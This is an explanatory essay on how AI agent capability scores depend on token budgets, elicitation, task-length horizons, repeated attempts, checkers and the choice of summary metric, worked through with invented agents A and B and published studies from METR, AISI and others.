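# How AI capability and risk estimates depend on time, compute and elicitation effort

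## What scores, budgets and horizons measure

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The developer, a government institute or an outside research group gives the system a set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or solving a hard mathematics problem, and reports the share it solves. Developers use the results to compare models, and both developers and governments use them to judge whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The share solved depends on the system, but also on how long the tasks are, how much computation the system may spend on each, how many attempts it gets, and how hard the testers work to bring out a good performance.

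Which of two agents looks more capable can depend on the token budget. In an invented example, agent A solves 40% of the tasks in a test at every budget from 1 million tokens upwards. Agent B solves 25% of the same tasks at 1 million tokens and gains 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget. The two tie at 10 million tokens, and at 100 million B leads by 55% to 40%.

Which agent scores higher depends on the token budget. A leads by 15 points at 1 million tokens and B leads by 15 points at 100 million, so two testers who stop at different budgets can report opposite rankings and both be right. Asking for B's "true" score with no limit on spending does not help much either. If B's trend continued, its score would reach 100% at 100 billion tokens, so it must level off by then, but only a longer and more expensive test could show where.

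### The parts of a test

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Inference compute, which many papers call "test-time compute", is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens. A model alone only produces text. Developers make an agent by connecting the model to tools that let it run code, search the web or edit files. The software that connects them is called the scaffold, or harness. The simplest scaffold runs a loop in which the model proposes an action and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, until the model submits an answer or the test ends.

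Such a loop can run far beyond a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models with context windows as small as 200,000 tokens but allowed up to 30 million tokens per run in its main experiment. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model summarise the earlier turns and carry on from the summary.

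The budget is how much the agent may use on a task before the test stops it, measured in tokens, turns of the loop, hours or money. Converting between these units depends on how fast and how wordy the model is. To compare published limits on one scale, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each limit would have applied. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, came to as much as 16 million tokens. A limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, came to as much as 7.3 million. The team counted every token the model read, wrote or used in reasoning, and the same limit applied only to written tokens would be much looser.

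A budget of 100 million tokens can cover one long run or ten separate runs of 10 million each. One long run (serial compute) gives the agent room to explore, notice an error and repair it. Separate runs (parallel compute) give it fresh starts, which help when a run goes wrong early and never recovers. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That number is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good automatic checks can do this easily, but a patient with ten different pieces of medical advice cannot. The description of agent B omitted how its tokens were split between runs and whether a successful attempt could be identified, so even B's full curve is an incomplete account of how it reached 55%.

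Elicitation is the work that testers do to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the main test on separate tasks, with six runs per task. Using separate tasks keeps them from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that produce the score. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

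### Why a score on a rising curve is a lower bound

A capability curve plots a system's score against its budget. McFadyen and colleagues draw it by noting, for each run *i*, the final credited score *sᵢ* and the number of tokens *κᵢ* at which the run first reached it. On a pass-or-fail task *sᵢ* is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. The run counts as zero before *κᵢ* and as *sᵢ* from then on, and the curve is the average over all *N* runs:

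$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

A curve built this way cannot fall. Stopping the runs early can only miss later successes, so the score at the stopping point is a lower bound on what the same set-up would score with more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post that draws partly on the same experiments, makes this point about curves that are still rising when the test ends. In AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

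For the invented agents, a test at 1 million tokens gives a lower bound of 40% for A and 25% for B. A's bound is also its final score, but B's score keeps rising with budget, so its bound is true but nearly useless. Distinguishing the two cases requires a score at a second budget. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in budget, and treat anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth. By this measure, agent B would show 15 points at every budget. Agent A would show zero because it has reached a plateau, the part of a curve where more budget adds almost nothing.

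The bound holds only for one set-up and is subject to chance, because the number of runs is limited. A plateau doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, since a cap on turns, a timeout or poor handling of the context window can also flatten the curve. The bound also depends on generous scoring, because the formula credits a run with a correct answer even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or only the last submission, and solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. The lower rate applies to users who accept the agent's final submission.

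A score that underestimates what an agent could do on a test with more tokens can still overestimate how useful the agent would be at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical value because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

### Three meanings of "time horizon"

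People who write about AI capability use "time horizon" to mean the length of a task, the time allowed in a test, or the period a risk assessment must cover. Confusing these meanings leads to serious misreadings.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. METR estimates that time for each task, fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, and reads off the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% or 80% chance of success. "Task-length horizon" would be a clearer name. In a post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Agents that complete these tasks are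 typically several times faster than people, so the figure is not the time the agent can work alone, though readers often take it that way. It also does not measure the volume of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

The time allowed in a test is a budget. A tester can give an agent one hour for a task that takes a person five, or set a token limit and no time limit. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person needs, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first and lowers the task-length horizon. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated 80% horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. A task-length horizon reported without a budget therefore has the same defect as B's score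 reported without one.

The calendar period is the time over which a safety judgement has to hold. For a developer releasing a model, that means at least until the next review, and perhaps much longer if the company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), since nobody can recall them afterwards. AISI points out that token prices fall over time, bringing once-prohibitive budgets within reach. Suppose a group can afford 10 million tokens per task today and the price drops tenfold before the next review. The same money then buys 100 million tokens, so agent B's score rises from 40% to 55% with no change to the agent, while agent A's score stays the same. An assessor covering the whole period should read the curve at the budget people will be able to afford at the end of the period.

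### How single scores became standard

Researchers were reporting single scores before there were AI agents. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks from 2018, had private test data, an evaluation server and a single overall score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human estimate of 87.1, though it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. The replacement benchmark, also called SuperGLUE, kept the public leaderboard and the single score, which weights its eight tasks equally because the team had no fair criterion for weighting them differently.

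The convention spread because it was convenient, and researchers soon read more into the averages than the way they were constructed could support. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how researchers came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general marker of progress in language processing. When a Microsoft model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human average of 89.8, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reminded readers that this did not mean the model outscored humans on every task.

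Leaving out the inference budget did little harm at the time, because a model of that generation read a short passage and returned a label, with hardly any budget to vary. The budget for training and tuning mattered more, since which model came out best depended on it. *Show Your Work* (2019) therefore recommended that researchers report the expected performance of their best model as a curve over that budget. This is the same problem as with agents A and B, but at an earlier stage of development. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator proposed for these curves was biased and derived an unbiased one.

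Test scores for reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, depend partly on how many tokens the model can use during the test. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and developers train it to do this well. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer. A reasoning model considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settles on the coffee bean. The better answer takes more tokens, and on harder problems a model can go on using them for much longer.

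Agents can repeatedly act and correct their mistakes, which allows them to attempt tasks that take many hours. Evaluators still usually score every agent at one fixed level of spending, according to METR's survey of capability metrics. METR considers this good enough when scores level off early as spending rises.

### Capability, ordinary use and risk

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The budget is one of those conditions, so it is part of any statement about capability. The choice of test also matters. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between benchmarks, which give testers control over a standard environment, and long open-ended tasks in realistic settings. The open-ended tasks come closer to showing the most a system can do, but they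 cannot cleanly rank models.

Day-to-day use is a separate question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts until it stops for any reason, lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic compares these figures with METR's time-horizon estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

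That may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, and Anthropic itself warns that the figures are not directly comparable. Five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent working seven times as fast would finish such a task in about 41 minutes, which is within the length of the longest turns. The trend is better evidence, because the longest turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026. If new capability alone had caused that growth, the turns should have jumped in length when new models were released, and they did not.

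Tests can also make a system look readier for work than it is. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, written when the best systems had task-length horizons of about an hour, asks why so little hour-long work had been automated. People still write emails, for example, though most take less than an hour. Reliability is part of the reason. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of five hours does not justify handing over every shorter task. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs.

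Estimating risk requires still more information. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A capability score measures neither, though it helps show who could do what. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets bear on what well-funded groups could achieve, while results at low budgets bear on misuse by people with few resources. If the invented test consisted of steps in a cyberattack, agent A would be the greater worry when used by someone who can spend 1 million tokens on each task, and agent B when used by someone who can spend 100 million. Neither curve shows how likely either person is to try, whether safeguards would stop them or how much damage would follow.

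## How success should change with task length and repeated attempts

A 50% task-length horizon of two hours gives only one point on the curve of success rate against task length. Estimating how often the agent will finish a half-hour job, or how short a job must be before the agent almost never fails, requires an assumption about how failures build up as tasks get longer. The usual assumptions give similar estimates near the 50% point but very different ones away from it.

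### A constant risk of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes in the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. Success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays with time. For a task of length *t* and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*,

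$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If it is 2 hours, the agent completes 84% of 30-minute tasks, 25% of 4-hour tasks and 6% of 8-hour tasks. Turning the formula round gives the task length at which the agent succeeds at some other rate *p*:

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For the same agent the 80% horizon is about 39 minutes, and the 99% horizon is under 2 minutes.

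Ord reasons that a long task is a series of smaller ones, all of which the agent must complete. The pieces need not be equal, as long as the chance of success depends only on their total length. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of completing it. This explains why an agent with a 50% horizon of one day can't reach a two-day horizon by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of finishing both.

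Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter fewer. He ran no formal test, but comparing the horizons gives a rough one, because a constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original horizon paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models. Noise is a poor explanation for a gap that is consistently wider than a constant failure rate implies. However, METR reads both horizons off its logistic curves, so the ratio partly reflects that choice of curve.

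People's results depart much further from the constant-rate model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts 0.4% success. Ord mistakenly gives the prediction as 6.25%, so the departure he noticed is larger than he thought.

### A failure rate that changes along the task

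Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, has a standard next step. The Weibull curve adds a parameter *k* that lets the failure rate rise or fall along the way:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* = 1, this reduces to the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If *k* is above 1, the failure rate rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out.

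In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates at every point along the task, but *k* had hardly moved. For an agent with a 2-hour half-life the change matters a good deal:

| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
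|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

The agent with the falling failure rate does better on long tasks and worse on short ones, because more of its failures come early. Values of *k* between about 0.6 and 0.8 also reproduce the four-to-sixfold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons.

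The data do not settle which curve to use. In March 2026 METR refitted its data with a range of curves, each time leaving out one family of related tasks and predicting the results on it. The Weibull and logistic curves did similarly well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, so a 99% horizon calculated from these data depends mostly on the analyst's choice of curve. Telling the two curves apart would take many results on very easy tasks, where failures are rare and, according to METR, models occasionally fail for no obvious reason.

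### Mixed tasks can imitate a falling rate

METR's curve doesn't establish that agents become safer as a task goes on, because it compares different tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

Suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant within each task. Overall, the agent completes 45% of the 2-hour tasks. A single constant-rate curve through that point would predict 4% success at 8 hours, but the true figure is 25%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. An analyst who fitted a Weibull curve to these results would find *k* well below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

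Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a precise version. If tasks differ in difficulty, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, the *k* fitted to the curve is only a lower limit on the *k* within a task. So a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

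Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate is constant over the length of a task. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Differences in difficulty don't affect this, since both runs are of the same task. If the rate rises within a task, two one-hour runs will both succeed more often than one two-hour run will, because the risk of failure is higher in the second hour than in the first.

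Zhao made this comparison on METR's run-by-run data, and no model's 95% interval indicated a falling rate in any of the main analyses. In METR's first data release, comparisons between separately launched runs indicated a rising rate for all five leading models. The results from the second release are less clear. The same comparison indicated a rising rate for three of five leading models, but for none of ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing and dropped those whose length it had estimated.

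All of this assumes that runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one carried on for longer. METR's data cannot confirm the second assumption because they include no task at two lengths. So there is weak evidence that the rate falls and tentative evidence that it rises.

### Errors that compound over steps

An experimenter who builds the task can lengthen it at will. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from what is in effect the half-life model with steps in place of minutes. They assume that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the model never repairs an error. A task of *H* steps then succeeds with probability *p* to the power *H*, and the number of steps a model can manage at success rate *s* is

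$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 90% step accuracy, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. The first tenfold increase took a gain of nine percentage points and the second took less than one, so a benchmark made of single steps would show progress slowing sharply. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete.

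To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A harder version measured the longest list of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the formula held, their step accuracies would be about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect.

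In the turn-by-turn version, however, the formula failed. When they answered without reasoning beforehand, most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even at a constant accuracy of 99%, their chance of a flawless record would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15 turns because its accuracy declined over successive turns.

Part of the decline in accuracy came from the growing length of the text. To find what caused the rest, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The models were continuing the pattern of mistakes in their own history. Larger models did this just as much, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

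*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar decline on other synthetic tasks, with step accuracy falling from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. The study deserves less weight because it used older models. In 28 of its 36 combinations of model and task, a constant-rate curve still fitted overall success better than the two alternatives Mittal tried, so a constant-rate curve can fit best of those tested even when the risk at each step is changing.

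Self-correction, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate the length of task a model can complete. If a model with 99% step accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 ruins the task, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairs also use tokens, so a tight budget can remove much of the benefit. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first, but they filled their context windows sooner and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

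Software development is a more realistic test, and a constant failure rate predicts the results fairly well up to the first mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests agents on 280 chains of 20 coding requests built from the histories of real projects. Each request starts a fresh conversation on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests grade the work without the agent seeing the results. Ten recent models completed an average of 95% of requests when given them one at a time. At that rate, they should complete 20 in a row 36% of the time. They completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test, and the failure rate per request did not fall as the chains went on.

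After a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Agents repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests by the end of the chain, but this raised the share of chains that finished in working order from 39% to 51%. So agents may make their first mistake at a roughly steady rate, while their chance of finishing depends on how much damage the mistake does and whether anything prompts a repair. The comparison with METR's tasks is limited because agents in this test start each request in a fresh conversation, where they can see the code their earlier mistakes left but not the record of those mistakes.

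### Repeated attempts

A tester who can't make the agent more reliable can let it try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

(Here *k* is the number of attempts, not the Weibull parameter.) An agent that succeeds 1% of the time on every task has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An agent that always solves 1% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average score with one attempt per task, but it still solves only 1% of them with 100 attempts.

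The formula therefore needs the success rate of each task, and averaging has to come last:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

for *M* tasks with success rates *pᵢ*. Real test suites lie between the two imaginary agents. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the case in which the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With a mean of 1%, and with most tasks close to zero (parameters 0.1 and 9.9), 100 attempts give about 22% and 1,000 attempts about 37%. If every task had the same 1% rate, 1,000 attempts would solve practically everything. The easier tasks fall early and leave a remainder that yields very slowly.

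The simple formula can be far off, as the coding chains show. The ten agents averaged 51% on one attempt. If every attempt at every chain had had a 51% chance of success, the agents would have completed 99.7% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. Cuadron and Gupta found 71%. Different models also tended to fail on the same chains, and all ten agents failed the first attempt on the same 16%. Repeated runs on METR's tasks tend to have the same outcome too. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

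Testers usually estimate pass@k by running each task more than *k* times. Given *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, they calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 successes in 10 attempts, this estimator gives 78% for *k* = 5. Putting the observed 20% into the simple formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of formal theorem proving, uses the estimator for each problem and then averages across problems. The runs for a given task must still be independent. If they share a faulty server or a fixed random seed, ten runs may provide little more information than one.

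Some uses require every attempt to succeed, which may change how agents rank. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Grok completed 80% of the tasks at least once and Opus completed 68%. But Opus completed 24% of the tasks all eight times, while Grok completed only 4%, or one task, that consistently. These differences amount to a handful of tasks, too few to show much about which model is better in general. Still, a bank that needs consistent success and a researcher who needs one good answer might reasonably choose different models based on these results.

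### Why extra attempts need a check

Someone still has to find the successful answer among the 100 attempts, because picking one at random gives only a 1% chance of success. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes picking the best of several outputs from majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Voting doesn't require anyone to judge the answers, but it works only when the correct answer is also the most common, which is unlikely at a 1% success rate.

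A mediocre check is not much better than none. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. However many attempts the agent makes, the chance that the accepted answer is right cannot exceed

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With *p* at 1% and a checker that passes 5% of bad answers, the limit is 17%. If the checker passes only one bad answer in 1,000, the limit rises to 91%. Harder tasks produce more wrong answers for each right one, so the checker must pass a smaller share of them to keep the same limit.

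In theorem proving, a program can verify each proof, so nearly all of the gain from retrying is usable. Reviewing code is much harder. When Cuadron and Gupta had the ten models judge finished work, including work the models had done themselves, the judgments were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected about half of the correct ones. A team that used one of these models to choose among another model's attempts would keep very little of the gain from 51% to 71%.

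The timing of checks also matters. An agent with a constant failure rate and a 2-hour half-life has a 6% chance of completing an 8-hour task, and eleven attempts raise the chance of at least one success to just above 50%. If a reliable check is available only at the end, the agent needs 16 full attempts on average, or 128 hours of work in human time. If someone can check each 2-hour quarter before the next begins, the agent needs an average of two attempts per quarter, or 16 hours in all. The coding agents also benefited from checks along the way, though less. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, and mistakes that the agent had repaired no longer hurt later requests.

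### Rare harmful outputs

The arithmetic of retries also applies to failures. Suppose a system produces a harmful output once in 100,000 queries. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of producing none, since 0.99999 to the power 10,000 is 0.905. A million queries from users, which could be less than a day's traffic for a popular service, will produce about ten.

A test that finds no harmful outputs therefore supports a much weaker claim than it seems to. After *n* queries, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 10,000 queries, that is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 harmful outputs in a million queries. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output.

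Independence matters as much for harmful outputs as it does for successes. If every query has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, running the same 10,000 test prompts a hundred times should produce about ten. If instead only one prompt in 100,000 produces the harmful output, but does so every time, the tester has a 90% chance of finding nothing however often they repeat the test, and would need new prompts to improve their chances. A malicious user who finds one of the bad prompts can get the harmful output whenever they like.

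## Ways to reduce a capability curve to one number

A regulator setting a threshold, or a company choosing between agents, usually wants one number instead of a curve. METR's July 2026 survey of capability metrics collects the main ways to get one. Each keeps one feature of the curve and drops the others, so the choice of metric can determine which of two agents ranks higher.

Some of the measures compare an agent with a person given the same money. Suppose that tokens cost $1 per million, and that a person paid *x* dollars per task scores 30·log₁₀(*x*) percent on the same test. From $1 upwards, the three curves are

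$$s_A(x)=40,\qquad s_B(x)=25+15\log_{10}x,\qquad s_H(x)=30\log_{10}x$$

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| $10 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| $100 | 40% | 55% | 60% |

### Measures that use only the agent's curve

Most evaluators report the score at a fixed budget, *s*(*x̄*). Both agents score 40% at $10, but this number doesn't show that a larger budget would help only B.

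A tester can instead raise the budget until the score stops rising, and report the plateau:

$$s(x_p),\qquad x_p=\min\left\{x:\frac{ds}{d\log_{10}x}<\varepsilon\right\}$$

where *ε* is a slope small enough to ignore. A's plateau is 40%. B has no plateau in the range shown, so the measure gives no answer for it. The plateau score also drops the price of getting there. An agent that levels off at 40% after spending $1 gets the same number as one that levels off at 40% after spending $10,000.

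Fixing the score and reporting the budget puts the price back:

$$s^{-1}(\bar s)=\inf\{x: s(x)\ge \bar s\}$$

A capability curve can be reduced to the cost of reaching a fixed score. Model A needs $1 to reach 40%, and model B needs $10. B needs $46 to reach 50%, which A can't reach at any price. Researchers often use this measure to track how fast AI is getting cheaper. It would capture all progress if each new model did exactly what the last one did for a constant fraction of the cost. METR doubts that this condition holds, because newer models also reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price.

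The returns to spending describe how steeply the curve rises. Analysts usually use either the points gained per tenfold increase in budget or the elasticity, which is the percentage gain in score per 1% increase in spending:

$$b=\frac{ds}{d\log_{10}x},\qquad e=\frac{d\ln s}{d\ln x}$$

Measured in percentage points gained per tenfold increase in spending, A gets 0, B gets 15 and the person gets 30. This number doesn't reflect how high the curve is, so an agent that scored 0% at $1 and 15% at $10 would get the same number as B. The points measure and elasticity can also give different impressions of the same agent. B gains the same number of points with each tenfold increase, but its elasticity falls from 0.26 at $1 to 0.12 at $100.

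A buyer who knows what a better score is worth can subtract the cost. If *U*(*s*, *x*) is the value of a score *s* obtained for *x* dollars, the expenditure-adjusted score *ŝ* is the free score that would be exactly as good as using the agent at its best budget:

$$U(\hat s,0)=\max_{x\ge 0}\,U(s(x),x)$$

If the buyer values each percentage point at $2, the best budget for B is $13, and its score net of cost is 35, against 39.5 for A. If each point is worth $10, the best budget for B rises to $65, and B scores 46 against A's 40. The adjusted score depends on the buyer as well as the agent, and a reader can't recover either the raw score or the budget from it. This method also simplifies by valuing every point equally. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

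*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning models, with a weight *λ* on compute use. At *λ* = 0.5, a 1% gain in accuracy justifies at most 2% more compute. Even at *λ* = 0, which ignores compute use, the best budget was below the largest one tested, because accuracy fell when the models reasoned for too long. AISI's curves can't show such a fall because they are cumulative.

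Another option, which METR's survey leaves out, is the area under the curve. *AgentBalance* (2025), a study of multi-agent systems, measures it up to a shared maximum budget. The result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Between $1 and $100, B averages 49% and A averages 40% on a linear dollar axis. On a logarithmic axis, which gives smaller budgets more weight, both average 40%.

### Measures that compare the agent with a person

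METR argues for comparing agents with people because the comparison might help evaluators with untested tasks. If an agent's human-equivalent time were stable across tasks, an evaluator could predict its performance on a new task from the time a person would need.

The binary version starts with a reference score *s̄* for each task. The tester works out what a person must spend to reach it, in time or money, and records only whether the agent reaches it too:

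$$x_H=s_H^{-1}(\bar s),\qquad \text{pass if } s_A(\bar x)\ge\bar s$$

METR's task-length horizon combines many such passes and failures into one human-equivalent time. Scoring only pass or fail discards the margin between the agent's score and the reference. If the reference is a person who spends $30 and scores 44%, agent A fails with 40%, just as it would have with 4%. But the tester needs only one point on the human curve, which is much cheaper than measuring the whole curve. Some tasks also have no partial scores, so pass/fail scoring loses nothing on them.

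The continuous version keeps the agent's score and finds what a person would have to spend to match it:

$$s_H^{-1}(s_A(\bar x))$$

With a budget of $100, agent B does as well as a person paid $68. At a wage of $60 an hour, that is 68 minutes of work. The 68-minute figure doesn't include the agent's cost, which in this case was higher than the person's.

In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that charges both sides for their spending. The expenditure horizon is the highest spending at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money:

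$$X=\sup\{x\ge 0: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$$

A matches people on budgets up to about $22, and B on budgets up to about $46. METR intended the measure for optimisation problems, where the score is continuous, and tried it on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In that contest, spending includes the computers used for experiments as well as tokens and wages.

METR uses a model of apple picking to explain why an agent that beats a person for $1,000 may not achieve twice the gain if it is run twice for $2,000. The agent picks quickly but can reach only some of the apples, so a second run has none left to pick within reach. The person is slower but can reach more of the tree. The model also implies that an agent will have a shorter horizon on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

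The expenditure horizon exists only if the agent's returns run out sooner than the person's. Once agents lead at every level of spending, the curves never cross. When they do cross, the crossing point can be sensitive to the estimate of human cost. METR expects the ratios between agents' horizons to stay the same under a uniform error in that estimate if the agents have the same elasticity, but A and B have different elasticities. If human work turned out to cost twice as much, A's horizon would double to $43 and B's would quadruple to $186.

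The horizon also leaves out how much cheaper the agent is before the curves cross. METR's measure of expenditure saving finds the budget at which the agent saves the most compared with paying a person for the same result:

$$\Delta x=\max_{x\ge 0}\left\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x\right\}$$

This reverses the ranking. A saves about $21, because it spends $1 on a result that would cost $22 from a person. B saves at most about $12, by spending about $12 on a result that would cost $23 from a person. A company that planned to use an agent for the cheap part of a job and pay a person for the rest might therefore prefer A, despite its shorter horizon.

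Finally, an evaluator can fix the score and divide the person's cost by the agent's:

$$\frac{s_H^{-1}(\bar s)}{s_A^{-1}(\bar s)}$$

At a score of 40%, a person costs 22 times as much as A and about twice as much as B. At 50%, B costs the same as a person, and A has no ratio because it never reaches that score. The ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is the other with every cost multiplied by the same factor. Unlike the expenditure horizon, the cost ratio still works when agents beat people at every level of spending.

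| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent spending with a $10 budget | $22 | $22 |
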